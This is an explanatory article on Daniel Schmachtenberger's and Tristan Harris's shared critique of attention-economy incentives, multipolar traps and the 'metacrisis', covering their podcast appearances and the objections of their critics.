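# Daniel Schmachtenberger and Tristan Harris: their joint appearances and shared critique of technology incentives

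## Who are Schmachtenberger and Harris, and what argument do they share?

Tristan Harris is an American technology ethicist and a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, a San Francisco nonprofit that campaigns against harmful design in consumer technology. Daniel Schmachtenberger is a writer and speaker on civilisational risk, the possibility that whole societies break down or destroy themselves. Since the late 2010s they have argued together, mostly on podcasts, that competition pushes technology companies into choices that harm the public, and that no company could safely stop making those choices alone. Harris came to this view through app design, and Schmachtenberger came to it through an interest in catastrophe.

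### Two careers

Harris performed magic as a child, and he often begins interviews with this because magicians learn to steer choices that other people believe are free. He studied computer science at Stanford University and took a class at the Persuasive Technology Lab, where B.J. Fogg taught students to build the psychology of persuasion into software. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 38*, an interview from about early 2020, Harris recalled that the material ranged from slot machine design to clicker training for dogs, and that the founders of Instagram took the same class. He also defended Fogg, who had warned the US Federal Trade Commission about persuasive technology in the 1990s and who, in Harris's view, is unfairly blamed for what the industry did next.

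Google bought Harris's start-up, Apture, in 2011. In 2013 he sent a few colleagues a 141-slide presentation urging the company to respect users' attention, and tens of thousands of Google employees eventually viewed it. *Designing responsibly in the attention economy* (Treseler, 2015) introduced him as a "philosopher at Google", while *It's Time for Tech Companies to Build More Humane Products* (Nusca, 2018) called him a design ethicist, the title that became standard. Harris left Google in December 2015 to run Time Well Spent, a campaign for products that help people spend their time as they wish. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg adopted the phrase as a goal for Facebook.

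In the same year, Harris, Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando founded the Center for Humane Technology. It briefs legislators, runs a course for product designers and produces a podcast, *Your Undivided Attention*, which Harris and Raskin host. It had 17 staff in 2024. Much of its wide reputation comes from *The Social Dilemma* (2020), a Netflix documentary in which Harris and other former technology workers explain how social media companies keep people on their screens. About 38 million households watched the film in its first month.

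Schmachtenberger has built his following through long interviews and recorded talks. He co-founded Neurohacker Collective, a wellness company, and directed its research, according to Civilization Emerging's *Homegrown Humans*. He also interviewed guests on the company's podcast, *Collective Insights*. His interests include existential risk, the decay of institutions and collective action problems, in which people would all gain by acting together but have no way to do so, according to Helena's profile page, *Daniel Schmachtenberger*. He and the writer Charles Eisenstein (2019) discussed exponential technology, meaning technology that helps to build better versions of itself, and the need to leave behind systems in which one party gains at another's expense.

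Schmachtenberger is also a founding member of the Consilience Project, which aims to improve public dialogue and sensemaking, the ability of people and societies to work out what is true well enough to act on it. Its *About the Project* lists him under "Project Strategy" and also describes the Civilization Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on preventing civilisational risks. The project's central idea is the metacrisis, the claim that many global problems share a few underlying causes. Schmachtenberger counts three, which he calls generator functions. Academics and philanthropists who study the same dangers have paid the idea less attention than podcast audiences have. On a forum for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, *Why are we not talking more about the metacrisis perspective* asked why the community did not engage with Schmachtenberger's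 work. One reader replied that the concept seemed "pretty sus", but admitted that this was an uninformed first impression.

### How the trap works

The shared argument starts from the attention economy, in which free online services compete for users' time and sell it to advertisers. The longer people stay, the more a company earns. Keeping them there also causes harm that the company doesn't bear, such as teenagers losing sleep or an electorate no longer agreeing about basic facts. Economists call this kind of harm an externality because it falls on people other than those who cause it.

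In a race to the bottom, competitors each lower their standards because holding back alone would mean losing, and all of them end up worse off. This is one kind of multipolar trap, in which several actors each do what is best for themselves and together produce a result none of them wants. Other examples include fishing fleets that empty a sea and states in an arms race.

In an invented example of the mechanism, two companies run rival platforms. Each must choose between restrained design, which lets users leave when they have had enough, and aggressive design, which does everything possible to keep them. The numbers are profits.

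| | B is restrained | B is aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| **A is restrained** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 2, B earns 14 |
| **A is aggressive** | A earns 14, B earns 2 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

Suppose companies A and B can each be restrained or aggressive. If A expects B to be restrained, A earns 10 by being restrained too and 14 by being aggressive. If A expects B to be aggressive, A earns 2 by being restrained and 6 by being aggressive. Aggression earns A an extra 4 either way, and B faces the same payoffs, so both end up with 6, although each would earn 10 if both were restrained. Neither can fix this alone, because a company that reforms by itself drops from 6 to 2. The payoffs are the same even if the managers are decent people who dislike what they are doing.

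Now a regulator charges 5 for aggressive design. Against a restrained rival, a company earns 9 (14 minus 5) from aggression and 10 from restraint. Against an aggressive rival, it earns 1 from aggression and 2 from restraint. Restraint is now the better choice in both cases, so the companies settle at 10 each and neither pays the penalty. Any penalty above 4 has this effect, whereas a penalty of 3 would leave both companies aggressive and poorer. The penalty must also apply to both companies. If the regulator can reach only A, then A holds back and earns 2 while B stays aggressive and earns 14.

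The table also leaves out that real companies compete repeatedly, which gives them a way out. If each can see what the other is doing and threatens to answer aggression with permanent aggression, a company that cheats gains 4 now but loses 4 in every later round. Restraint is the better choice as long as a company values each round at least half as much as the one before it. Such truces are fragile when newcomers with nothing to lose keep arriving or when outsiders cannot inspect the design. A more basic objection is that the 14 may be wrong. If users disliked aggressive design enough to leave, the aggressive company would gain nothing and there would be no trap. Researchers have since run experiments on social media feeds to find out whether such design does hold people and what it does to them.

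Harris's favourite example is infinite scroll, a feed that never ends, which Raskin invented before he helped found the Center. A page that ends gives the reader a moment to decide whether to continue. Harris told The Jim Rutt Show that once one company removes that moment, its rivals have to remove it too, and that the same pressure applies to autoplay videos and filters that beautify faces. He called these multipolar traps on attention. He thought publishers were in one as well, because a science magazine that refuses to exaggerate a climate story loses readers to one that exaggerates.

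### The *Collective Insights* conversation

The two men set out most of this together on the podcast *Collective Insights*, where Schmachtenberger interviewed Harris. The recording dates from about mid-2018. The podcast's feed, Neurohacker Collective's *Collective Insights* (2018), lists the episode under a copyright line for that year, and Harris complains during the interview about "GDPR emails", the notices companies sent around May 2018 when a new European data protection law took effect. Schmachtenberger says he and Harris had by then been discussing these subjects for a couple of years.

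Harris starts with Facebook's business model, in which users pay nothing and the company sells their attention to advertisers. Because attention is finite, Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and Snapchat each have to become more aggressive as they compete for it. In Civilization Emerging's transcript, *How Social Media and Ai Hijack Your Brain*, Harris calls this a "race to the bottom of the brainstem", though he says the brain stem is "just a metaphor". He means that the companies compete to trigger ever more basic reactions, such as outrage, fear and the craving for approval, because these hold people more reliably than reflection does.

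The reply Harris hears most often is that people have always worried about new media, and he gives four reasons why this time is different. People carry their phones all day and, by his count, check them 150 times. The apps also influence people's standing among their friends, which television never could. Software predicts what will keep each person watching. Everyone also gets a different feed, so two people with the same 500 friends would see different news. Harris attributes these separate feeds to competition, because a feed that showed people how many others disagree with them would be less compelling, and Facebook would lose ground to its rivals.

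Researchers in artificial intelligence worry about a future system that pursues some goal beyond anyone's control. Harris says that the Facebook newsfeed "is a runaway AI" already, and that YouTube's recommendations are another, with both pursuing the simple goal of keeping people on the site. He compares a viewer who means to watch one video and stops two hours later to Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion who lost to a computer. Schmachtenberger adds that people do not know they are playing. He calls Facebook "an agent that looks like a tool". He says it does not aim to make anyone a racist or an addict but is indifferent to whether it does, so "it just happens to be guiding the world as an externality", in Civilization Emerging's transcript.

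"Runaway" overstates the case in one respect, because engineers could steer the system when journalists gave the company a reason to. In his 2019 talk *Humane*, Harris said YouTube had already turned down its recommendations of flat-earth, anorexia and anti-vaccine videos. He argued that reporters had caught those three problems in English, but that nobody was checking most other subjects in most other languages. That is a fair point about oversight, but it means the loss of control lies more in the company's incentives and staffing than in the software.

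In their conversation, Schmachtenberger and Harris discuss whether clicks reveal what people want. Schmachtenberger, playing a Facebook representative, argues that if somebody keeps searching for cute animals, the company is only helping by finding more of them. Economists call this reasoning revealed preference, the idea that choices show what people want better than their words do. Harris answers with the example of a man who says he wants to go to the gym. Each time he says so, somebody puts a box of donuts in front of him, he eats them, and the observer concludes that he didn't really want to go. If a friend had called instead to say she was on her way to the gym down the street, he would have gone. Clicks therefore depend on the options people are shown as well as on the people themselves, and Facebook chooses those options.

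Schmachtenberger, still in character, objects that this is paternalism, with the company acting as everyone's parent. Harris replies that "we already are big brother". He argues that a company that arranges the options for two billion people influences their choices whether or not it means to, so the只 question left is whether it takes responsibility for the effects. Dropping the role, Schmachtenberger agrees that people are responsible for themselves, but not exclusively, which is why nobody relies on a five-year-old's self-control around cocaine. These replies refute the claim that a feed can be neutral, but they don't settle who should choose the options people see, or by what standard. What people say they want is also imperfect evidence, since many overstate how much they want to go to the gym.

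Harris's partial answer is to hold Facebook to the duty that the law places on lawyers and doctors. They know far more than their clients and hear their secrets, so the law makes them fiduciaries, bound to act in the client's interest. Facebook knows more than either, yet it deals with its users under an ordinary contract. Harris compares it to a priest who hears two billion confessions and makes his living by selling access to them. Schmachtenberger likes the proposal, but says that if Facebook alone accepted such a duty, its share price would plummet and "someone else who's willing to do the same thing beats them". This is the drop from 6 to 2 in the table. Harris concedes the point and compares the advertising model to fossil fuels, which an economy cannot replace overnight. A few minutes later, Schmachtenberger points out that they will both share the episode on Facebook, and Harris doesn't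 suggest a better channel.

### Sensemaking, and who brought what

Most of the public debate in 2018 was about addiction and wasted time. Harris tells Schmachtenberger that he now thinks the graver danger is that people's sensemaking has fractured, so that they live in separate realities while believing they share one. Schmachtenberger says that technology keeps increasing the power of people's choices while damaging the understanding on which they base them. The same false belief may do far more harm among people with modern weapons and industry than among people with hand tools. He says that confident sources contradict one another on questions that matter more than anything in his own feed, such as how dangerous AI is and how far climate change has gone. He thinks feeds make this worse because simple certainties spread more easily than complicated truths, and people with rival certainties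 divide into entrenched camps.

Harris speaks of loneliness, depression and teenage suicide. Schmachtenberger calls these terrible but says that a third world war or a general environmental collapse would be on another scale, and that broken sensemaking could be making both more likely. The two men describe people who were surprised by Donald Trump's election and the Brexit vote, and feeds that showed opposite pictures of the Standing Rock protests. These examples show that people saw different things in 2016, but not that societies understood the world better before, and neither man proposes a way to measure that.

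Harris credits Schmachtenberger when he discusses the fracturing of sensemaking, saying, "I learned a lot of this speaking with you, Daniel". About two years later, he referred listeners of The Jim Rutt Show to Schmachtenberger on the same subject. He credits the legal point about unequal knowledge to "Jordan", probably Jordan Greenhall, whose essay on sensemaking the episode notes list.

Harris had reached the idea of a race for attention on his own. He dates his concern to his arrival at Google, when he noticed that more and more of his friends in the industry were working on how to keep people on screens and few were asking whether it did them any good. His 2013 slides and his September 2015 interview with Treseler both came before the "couple years" of conversation that Schmachtenberger mentions. It is harder to tell which of them first had some of their other ideas. Harris's 2019 talk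 was about "human downgrading", his name for the combined damage to attention, relationships and shared truth, and he warned that humanity's problems were growing while its capacity to agree on them shrank. Schmachtenberger had made a very similar point about choices and sensemaking the year before.

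## What did they argue in "A Problem Well-Stated Is Half-Solved"?

On 25 June 2021, Schmachtenberger was the guest on episode 36 of *Your Undivided Attention*. The producers introduced him as "a friend and mentor of Tristan Harris" in the episode notes, the Center for Humane Technology's *A Problem Well-Stated Is Half-Solved with Daniel Schmachtenberger* (2021), and said they looked forward to using his ideas in later episodes. The edited version, Your Undivided Attention's *A Problem Well-Stated is Half-Solved* (2021), lasts 37 minutes. The Center also released an unedited version of about two hours, which is also available as Civilization Emerging's *What's Really Driving Global Problems in the World Today?*. On 9 July, Schmachtenberger joined Harris and the podcast's executive producer, Stephanie Lepp, for an online discussion the Center held for listeners. The video is on Civilization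 Emerging's *YUA Podcast Club*.

Schmachtenberger makes the argument, which is much wider than the one about feeds. He treats addiction, disinformation, polarisation and climate change as symptoms of a single metacrisis, and thinks a society that tackles them one at a time will fail. He had set out much of this reasoning about two years earlier in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 7*, where the host, a former corporate executive, kept asking why ordinary regulation wouldn't be enough.

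### Why narrow fixes backfire

Schmachtenberger starts with how problems are connected. If a government fights elephant poaching but ignores hunger, hungry people may turn to poaching a species even closer to extinction. A platform that answers misinformation with fact-checks may worsen polarisation. Both examples come from the Center's notes.

Some evidence supports the poaching example. Fobar (2023) reported in National Geographic on a study of more than 10,000 elephant killings over nearly two decades in 30 African countries. The researchers measured health by the deaths of children under five, and wealth by surveys of things such as clean water and refrigerators. Fewer elephants died where people were healthier and wealthier. This is a correlation, and it doesn't show that poachers switch to rarer animals when elephants are protected.

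Narrow measures have had side effects as well. Sentient Media's *Elephant poaching is a humanitarian crisis too* reports that black-market ivory prices surged after China banned all ivory sales in 2017 and other Asian countries began to follow. But the narrow fix mostly worked. A conservationist on Metacast's *Elephant Conservation* said that over about ten years, Kenya and many other countries had curbed ivory poaching enough that it was no longer the main pressure on elephants, and that illegal killings now came more from conflicts between elephants and people.

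The fact-checking example is weaker. Political scientists once reported a "backfire effect", in which correcting a false belief strengthened it, but later experiments mostly failed to reproduce it. Fact-checks may still anger the people they correct, which is closer to what the Center claimed.

Schmachtenberger also expects new technologies to cause trouble because people define a problem by one or two measures, and a solution strong enough to move those measures affects many others. He told Rutt that the plough relieved local famines but spread deserts, and that the internal combustion engine rid cities of horse manure but brought oil spills and climate change. He added that checking a technology for every long-term side effect takes vastly more computation than inventing it, and he called the checking NP-hard, a computer science term for problems with no known efficient solution. The comparison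 is loose, since the term applies only to exactly defined problems and he doesn't define one. The less technical claim, that inventing a technology takes less time than foreseeing its long-term effects, is easier to accept.

### The three generator functions

If many problems share a few causes, a society could address those causes instead of the individual problems. The Center's notes list three such causes, called generator functions. The first is rivalrous dynamics, in which one party gains by making another lose or by damaging something they share. Arms races are an example, as are the rival platforms described earlier. The second is "the subsuming of our substrate", which means consuming the things a society depends on, such as fertile soil or a stable climate. The third is exponential technology.

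People have always been rivals, so Schmachtenberger has to explain why rivalry should be fatal now. When he spoke to Rutt, he compared people with lions. Lions compete with gazelles, but mutations reach both species at a similar rate. Faster lions catch the slower gazelles, the faster gazelles breed, and the two species stay roughly matched. The strongest lion is also only perhaps twice as powerful as an average one, so it can't do much damage alone. Tools remove both limits. People can improve a trawler with a mile-long net far faster than fish can adapt, and a president with nuclear weapons can kill millions of times more people than an ordinary citizen can.

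No one keeps such an advantage for long. Rivals copy and improve each new weapon or business method, so they all keep getting more powerful. The damage grows too, because each is still trying to win at someone else's expense.

Schmachtenberger described the second generator function to Rutt as a loss of resilience. A forest grows back after a fire and a cut heals, but a burnt house or a broken laptop can't repair itself. He argued that people keep turning things that repair themselves into things that don't, and then run more and more energy through them.

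Harris's account of attention fits the second generator function, which in the Center's notes extends "from the degradation of our biosphere to the degradation of our attention". Harris had been making this comparison for years. In STVP's *A More Ergonomic Relationship with Tech* (2017), he likened the extraction of attention to the depletion of natural resources and called for a model based on renewal. According to Civilization Emerging's transcript of the *Collective Insights* conversation, he told Schmachtenberger that nobody had thought to conserve attention, and linked this to the "resource dynamics" that Schmachtenberger already knew well.

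The comparison of attention to soil and fisheries works better for some losses than for others. An overfished sea may take decades to recover, but a person who wastes an evening on a feed has a new evening the next day, and companies can't use up next year's hours in advance. Feeds could, however, wear down people's ability to concentrate, or the trust that lets them accept facts from strangers. The comparison holds if this happens faster than people can rebuild them, but if feeds only take up time, attention is an ordinary scarce good that companies compete for.

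The list of generator functions has changed. In the Rutt interview, Schmachtenberger treated technology mainly as a multiplier of rivalry, and he named another generator function, that breaking things is easier than building them. *Metacrisis*, an overview that calls him probably the concept's best-known proponent, includes perverse economic incentives and multipolar traps. Schmachtenberger told Rutt he could prove that three causes lie behind every catastrophic risk, but that the proof would take longer than they had. An asteroid strike is an obvious exception, so the claim can cover only the dangers that people create. Even for those, it is hard to prove the list complete because it differs from one account to another.

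### From one bomb to many dangers

"A Problem Well-Stated Is Half-Solved" argues that before the Second World War a society could destroy itself without destroying others, and that the atomic bomb changed this. In the Center's summary, the great powers responded with what Schmachtenberger might call the Bretton Woods order. It combined the 1944 agreements on money and trade, the United Nations, and mutually assured destruction (the knowledge that whoever launched a nuclear attack would be destroyed in retaliation).

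Schmachtenberger argued that this worked because there was one kind of danger and few states controlled it. Deterrence needs somebody to threaten. The United States and the Soviet Union each knew where the other was and could watch its missiles. A pandemic engineered by a small group might be untraceable, and its makers might not care whether they survived. Schmachtenberger asked Rutt to imagine somebody who has rigged a biological weapon to go off if he dies. No police force could arrest him safely. There are also now several nuclear states, and almost everyone contributes to the environmental damage.

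The Center writes in its notes that non-state actors already have "other catastrophe weapons", which overstates what such groups have shown they can do. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult with its own chemists, killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, but its attempts to spread anthrax failed. Schmachtenberger may still be right about the trend. The post-war order was also less secure than this history suggests, since the Cuban missile crisis nearly ended it in 1962.

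Schmachtenberger argues that weapons anyone can make leave two likely futures. He calls them attractors, meaning states towards which a system tends to drift. In chaos, nobody can stop the people who misuse the technology or the companies that push its harms onto everybody else. In oppression, a state stops them by watching and controlling everyone. The Center's notes give the West's failure to regulate its markets as the example of chaos and China's digital authoritarianism as the example of oppression. P2P Foundation's *Daniel Schmachtenberger on the Three Civilizational Attractors and the Metacrisis*, a sympathetic account, adds that trying to prevent either future makes the other more likely, because people who fear disorder accept surveillance, and people who fear surveillance weaken the institutions that keep order. Harris later took up the same two dangers when he spoke of a "narrow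 path". On Nate Hagens's podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he asked how to prevent the misuse of AI and also how to avoid concentrated power and ubiquitous surveillance.

### Does civilisation "inexorably self-terminate"?

According to the Center's notes, Schmachtenberger concludes that any civilisation that leaves the three generator functions in place will "inexorably self-terminate". In the Rutt interview, he reasons that rivals cause harm, technology multiplies that harm exponentially, and a finite planet can absorb only so much. His conclusion follows if harm does keep growing exponentially.

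But total harm depends on both how much power people have and how much damage each unit of power does. If power doubles while the damage per unit halves, total harm stays the same. A country can drive more and pollute less if its cars become clean enough. So the argument also needs the premise that societies which still contain rivals can't reduce the damage per unit of power as fast as technology adds to their power.

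The same gap appears if the danger is a sudden catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of one is 1 per cent every year. The chance of lasting a century is then about 37 per cent, and the chance of lasting a thousand years is about 1 in 23,000. Given enough time, collapse is almost certain. Now suppose that the yearly risk halves each century, to 0.5 per cent, then 0.25 per cent. The chance of survival still drops to 37 per cent in the first century, but in the long run it levels off at about 13 per cent. Those are terrible odds, but collapse no longer follows "inexorably". Long-run survival depends on whether the risk can keep falling while rivalry continues.

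Rutt, playing the "cheerful skeptic", proposed getting money out of politics and making polluters pay for their externalities. His carbon tax would start at $50 a ton and rise by $10 a year to $200. Schmachtenberger replied that such a programme was formally impossible. He argued that markets can't escape multipolar traps by themselves, so people create governments to enforce limits. But politicians need money and allies, and the companies that stand to lose from a law can fund its opponents, hire lobbyists or move abroad. Countries are also in a trap with one another, because a country that taxes carbon loses business to those that don't. The United Nations can't settle the matter by force when some of its members have nuclear weapons.

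Rutt suggested a tariff on goods from countries without the tax. Schmachtenberger answered that Brazil or Russia might keep buying from China, whose economy would continue to grow until voters elsewhere demanded repeal. These are good reasons to expect regulation to be weak, but a claim of formal impossibility needs stronger support because a single success would refute it.

### Rivals that did cooperate

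The Montreal Protocol is one such success. Chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and aerosol sprays, were destroying the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet radiation. In 1987 governments agreed to limit them, and later to phase them out. Every member of the United Nations has joined, production has almost ceased, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. The countries and chemical companies involved remained rivals. The treaty also used a stronger form of the measure Schmachtenberger doubted. Its members restricted trade in the gases with countries that hadn't joined, so staying out meant losing customers and suppliers.

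The Montreal Protocol had unusually favorable conditions. Few companies made the ozone-depleting gases, affordable substitutes arrived quickly, and rich countries paid poor ones to switch. In contrast, almost every industry has relied on fossil fuels, and some states depend on selling them. So the protocol disproves the impossibility claim, but it doesn't show that a carbon treaty would work as well.

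Arms control has a more mixed record. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has roughly 12,000 now, largely because Washington and Moscow made cuts, some under treaties that let each inspect the other. The remaining warheads are still enough for a catastrophe. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme. Rivals can limit a shared danger when each can see what the other is doing, which is harder with technologies that fit in an ordinary laboratory.

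In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, described communities of farmers and fishers who had shared water, pasture or fishing grounds for generations without private owners or a government in charge. The lasting arrangements tended to have clear membership, users who watched one another, and penalties that began small. Rutt raised her work because her communities manage a commons while the economy around them stays competitive. Schmachtenberger talked about markets and states in his reply and didn't address her cases. Later in the interview, though, he made a point close to her finding, that in a tribe small enough for everyone to know everyone, cheats get caught, so cheating isn't in anyone's interest. He thinks this breaks down in large societies, where people can harm strangers and hide the accounts. Ostrom's best-known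 cases are local, so they don't show whether he is right about large societies.

Near the start, Schmachtenberger gave Rutt a better reply than impossibility. He said that preventing one war or environmental collapse doesn't gain much time, because the same causes will soon produce another. The history of ozone protection partly supports him. Many manufacturers replaced chlorofluorocarbons with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, however, governments amended the same treaty to cut those as well, so the institution left by the first fix helped them deal with the problem it had created. Whether that is enough depends on whether institutions learn as quickly as new dangers appear, and Schmachtenberger estimates neither rate. Delay is also more useful than he allows if people use the time to build the broader solution he wants.

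### How specific is the third attractor?

Schmachtenberger calls that solution the third attractor, a future that avoids both chaos and oppression. According to the Center's notes, it depends on the people, "comprehensively educated and enabled by humane technology", and requires a new cultural Enlightenment. Metacast's *Daniel Schmachtenberger || Towards a Radical Cultural Enlightenment* (2022) describes the same remedy. But The Consilience Project's *In Search of the Third Attractor Part 1*, which introduces a two-part series from 2022, still raises the question of what a third option would look like.

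Schmachtenberger gave Rutt a more detailed and far more radical account than the Center's notes contain. He wanted a society in which nobody could gain by harming anyone else, and he knew of no way to build one with private property. People would have access to things without owning them, as shoppers share a supermarket's trolleys. A shared fleet might meet everyone's transport needs with about a twentieth of today's vehicles. To stop lone attackers without a surveillance state, he relied on close communities that would notice when somebody was becoming isolated or disturbed. Villages have often been good at this, but they have also enforced conformity, and it isn't clear that neighbours would recognise a dangerous experiment.

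Rutt said that he and others had tried to design such a society, under the name Game B, but gave up because none of them could see how to get there. Schmachtenberger conceded that nobody had adequately described the society itself either. In his thought experiment, a small group builds a society whose members have no reason to lie to one another, so they coordinate better and invent more. They export their inventions and publish their social methods for anyone to copy. Outsiders see the better life and join. He argued that rivals couldn't turn these methods into a weapon, since adopting them would remove the motive for using one. But rivals could copy the inventions without adopting the methods, and by his own account they copy every useful technology they see.

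The milder version in the Center's notes is circular. An educated public is supposed to bring technology under control, but the same technology is damaging that public's sensemaking. In Civilization Emerging's *Ep80 Daniel Schmachtenberger on Better Sensemaking*, Schmachtenberger says that people without a shared sense of what is true can't solve any of their problems. If that were strictly true, they couldn't repair their sensemaking either. Weakening the claim avoids this difficulty. Legislators who disagree about a great deal can still ban a particular design or fund better schools, and each step may make the next one easier. But the argument started from a distrust of such piecemeal reform.

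Some of his later proposals are easier to act on. In The Great Simplification (2024) he says that the best way to solve a problem is very often to undo something, but that markets reward people for making new things. Another episode of The Great Simplification (2024) with him opens with the precautionary principle, which puts the burden of proof on showing that a technology is safe when uncertainty is great and the consequences are irreversible. A legislature could write that into law, although it would have to decide how much uncertainty is too much and what counts as proof. It would also need other countries to do the same, or its companies would wait for approval while foreign rivals went ahead.

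## What did they tell Joe Rogan's audience, and does the evidence support it?

In November 2021, Harris and Schmachtenberger took their argument to a much larger audience, appearing together on episode 1736 of The Joe Rogan Experience. Rogan is a comedian and martial arts commentator whose long, loosely structured interviews had made his podcast one of the most popular in the world. Play Podcasts' *The Joe Rogan Experience* dates episode 1728 to 3 November, so at the show's usual pace episode 1736 came out in the second half of the month. Facebook was already in the news because the Wall Street Journal had begun publishing internal documents two months earlier, leaked by Frances Haugen, a former product manager at the company.

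### From feeds to gene editing

The Center for Humane Technology's *a deeper dive into the meta crisis* summarises the episode as a single argument, without saying which guest made which point. It is the argument Schmachtenberger made in 2018, that technology increases people's power while damaging their judgement, though the Center now calls those powers "god-like". By this argument, someone who worries mainly about engineered pandemics or AI also has reason to worry about social media.

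The Center's examples of god-like technology are the big social media platforms, the gene-editing tool CRISPR, deepfake videos and GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released the year before.

These examples call for different remedies. A handful of companies run the platforms, so regulators know whom to target, whereas CRISPR is worrying because thousands of laboratories can use it. Existing controls have had some success with gene editing. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, a court sent him to prison. British and American regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment, for sickle cell disease, in late 2023, after clinical trials.

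Harris compared society to a bowler aiming down the middle of a lane, where the gutters are the two futures Schmachtenberger calls chaos and oppression. The Center for Humane Technology says both gutters are getting wider, and suggests banning facial recognition and limiting virality, the speed at which posts spread.

The conversation also covered China, which in 2021 limited children to three hours of online games a week and drafted rules that would let users switch off algorithmic recommendations. In OGJRE's clip of the episode, *What China's Crackdown on Algorithm's Means for the US*, one speaker says he is terrified "that we have to become like China" to deal with the problem. But a country can adopt a rule like this without adopting China's system of government. In 2022 the European Union passed the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that isn't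 based on profiling the user.

The guests thought Apple was unusually well placed to help. Apple earns most of its money from devices and controls what apps on its phones may do, so it can set a rule for all the competing apps at once, like the regulator in the example of the two platforms. It had done so that April by requiring apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Meta, Facebook's parent company, later estimated that the change would cost it about $10 billion in 2022. However, the rule makes each hour of attention worth less to advertisers without giving companies a reason to want fewer hours. Apple also sells advertising, so it isn't a disinterested regulator.

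### Stone Age minds and godlike technology

Soon afterwards, Schmachtenberger was a guest of Zubin Damania, a doctor who broadcasts as ZDoggMD. Damania had just watched the Rogan episode and recalled its contrast between "paleolithic minds" and "godlike technology". The line comes from the biologist E. O. Wilson, who said at a Harvard debate in 2009 that humanity has Palaeolithic emotions, medieval institutions and godlike technology. Harris quoted it in his 2019 talk and again that December in a New York Times article, *Our Brains Are No Match for Our Technology*. He had been using it for more than two years before the Rogan episode, but Schmachtenberger could easily have found such a popular quotation independently.

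Damania left out the medieval institutions, the part of Wilson's line that people can most easily change. Unlike the brain's appetites, which nobody can change, laws can change within a year if a legislature rewrites them.

Schmachtenberger told Damania that "godlike" was no exaggeration for a species that can edit DNA and wipe out whole ecosystems. A chimpanzee may try several rocks and keep the one that cuts best, but early humans understood the idea of sharpness, so they could design increasingly sharp tools. Human appetites changed more slowly than the tools did. People evolved to crave salt, fat and sugar when these were scarce, and fast food now supplies all three without the nutrients that used to come with them. He thinks Facebook likes similarly offer approval without the intimacy or trust of friendship, causing a psychological version of obesity.

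This explains why a feed might be tempting, but not how strong the temptation is. Researchers can measure sugar's effect on body weight, but Schmachtenberger offers no comparable measurement for likes. Critics of Harris's work have challenged him over the same omission.

### What Harris's critics say

In December 2020, Robert Wiblin raised many of their objections with Harris on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation (Robert Wiblin and Keiran Harris, *Tristan Harris on the need to change the incentives of social media*, 2020). Wiblin was sympathetic to *The Social Dilemma* but thought it had left out the counterarguments.

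He began by raising past scares over new technology, such as bicycles and Pac-Man, an objection Harris had already answered in 2018. Harris now added that some of the old fears were right, because television did isolate people. He also said that most technology executives he knew kept their children off social media, which "really should tell you everything". This is weak evidence, since executives can be as wrong about their children as other parents.

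Wiblin then suggested that Harris was comparing social media with an ideal world. Tabloids sold sensational stories long before Facebook, television used cliffhangers to keep viewers through the advertisements, and people's friends and colleagues mostly shared their politics. Harris answered that text makes it easy to fake credibility, and that a conspiracy theorist ranting in pyjamas on a video call would convince fewer people. Even if he is right, that doesn't show that people were better informed before social media.

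They disagreed most about manipulation. Wiblin doubted that advertisements influenced him much, and Harris conceded that advertising "is not that persuasive overall". Harris objected to software that uses a "voodoo doll" built from each person's past clicks to predict what will keep them scrolling. But a few minutes later he warned that campaigns could identify and secretly target neurotic people, who he said "always respond to fear-based messages". The evidence on political advertising suggests otherwise. *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context, Message, Sender, or Receiver* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments that tested 49 advertisements on about 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the effect varied little between kinds of viewer.

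Other critics think that talk of mind control exaggerates the companies' ability to persuade. Cory Doctorow, a writer and digital rights campaigner, argued in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) that claims of irresistible persuasion are the industry's own sales pitch, and that its real power comes from monopoly. The historian Lee Vinsel (2021) coined "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats a company's boasts as if they were true and adds alarm. Their point matters for policy because, if Harris is right about competition, breaking up a monopoly could make the contest for attention fiercer.

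Harris also tended to avoid precise claims. He urged Wiblin to "zoom out and blur your eyes", because platforms change their algorithms so often that any specific accusation soon goes out of date. But a general accusation that he can maintain through every change to the algorithms is hard to refute. Harris himself said that YouTube had cut its recommendations of conspiracy theories and borderline material by 70 to 80 per cent. He thought this showed that the problem had been real and that campaigners had needed to shout to get a response.

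Harris cited some specific evidence, but not always accurately. He referred to an internal Facebook finding, reported in 2020, that the company's own recommendations accounted for 64 per cent of the times people joined extremist groups. He dated this to 2018, but it came from a 2016 presentation, and it doesn't show how many of those people would have found the groups anyway. He also said that the AI company DeepMind had admitted in a paper that YouTube had a self-reinforcing effect. That paper, *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019), analyses a mathematical model and simulations, and doesn't measure what happened to YouTube's viewers.

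### Does ranking by engagement promote divisive posts?

Researchers have since tested the narrower claims. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They compared the top tweets in each user's algorithmic feed with the newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants rated both sets of tweets but did not choose between the two feeds.

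The algorithm increased the share of hostile political tweets by about a fifth. Of the political tweets it selected, 62 per cent expressed anger and 46 per cent attacked the other political side, compared with 52 and 38 per cent in the chronological set. Readers also said that the selected tweets made them feel worse about their opponents. But most of the hostility was already present in the chronological set, in posts from accounts that people had chosen to follow.

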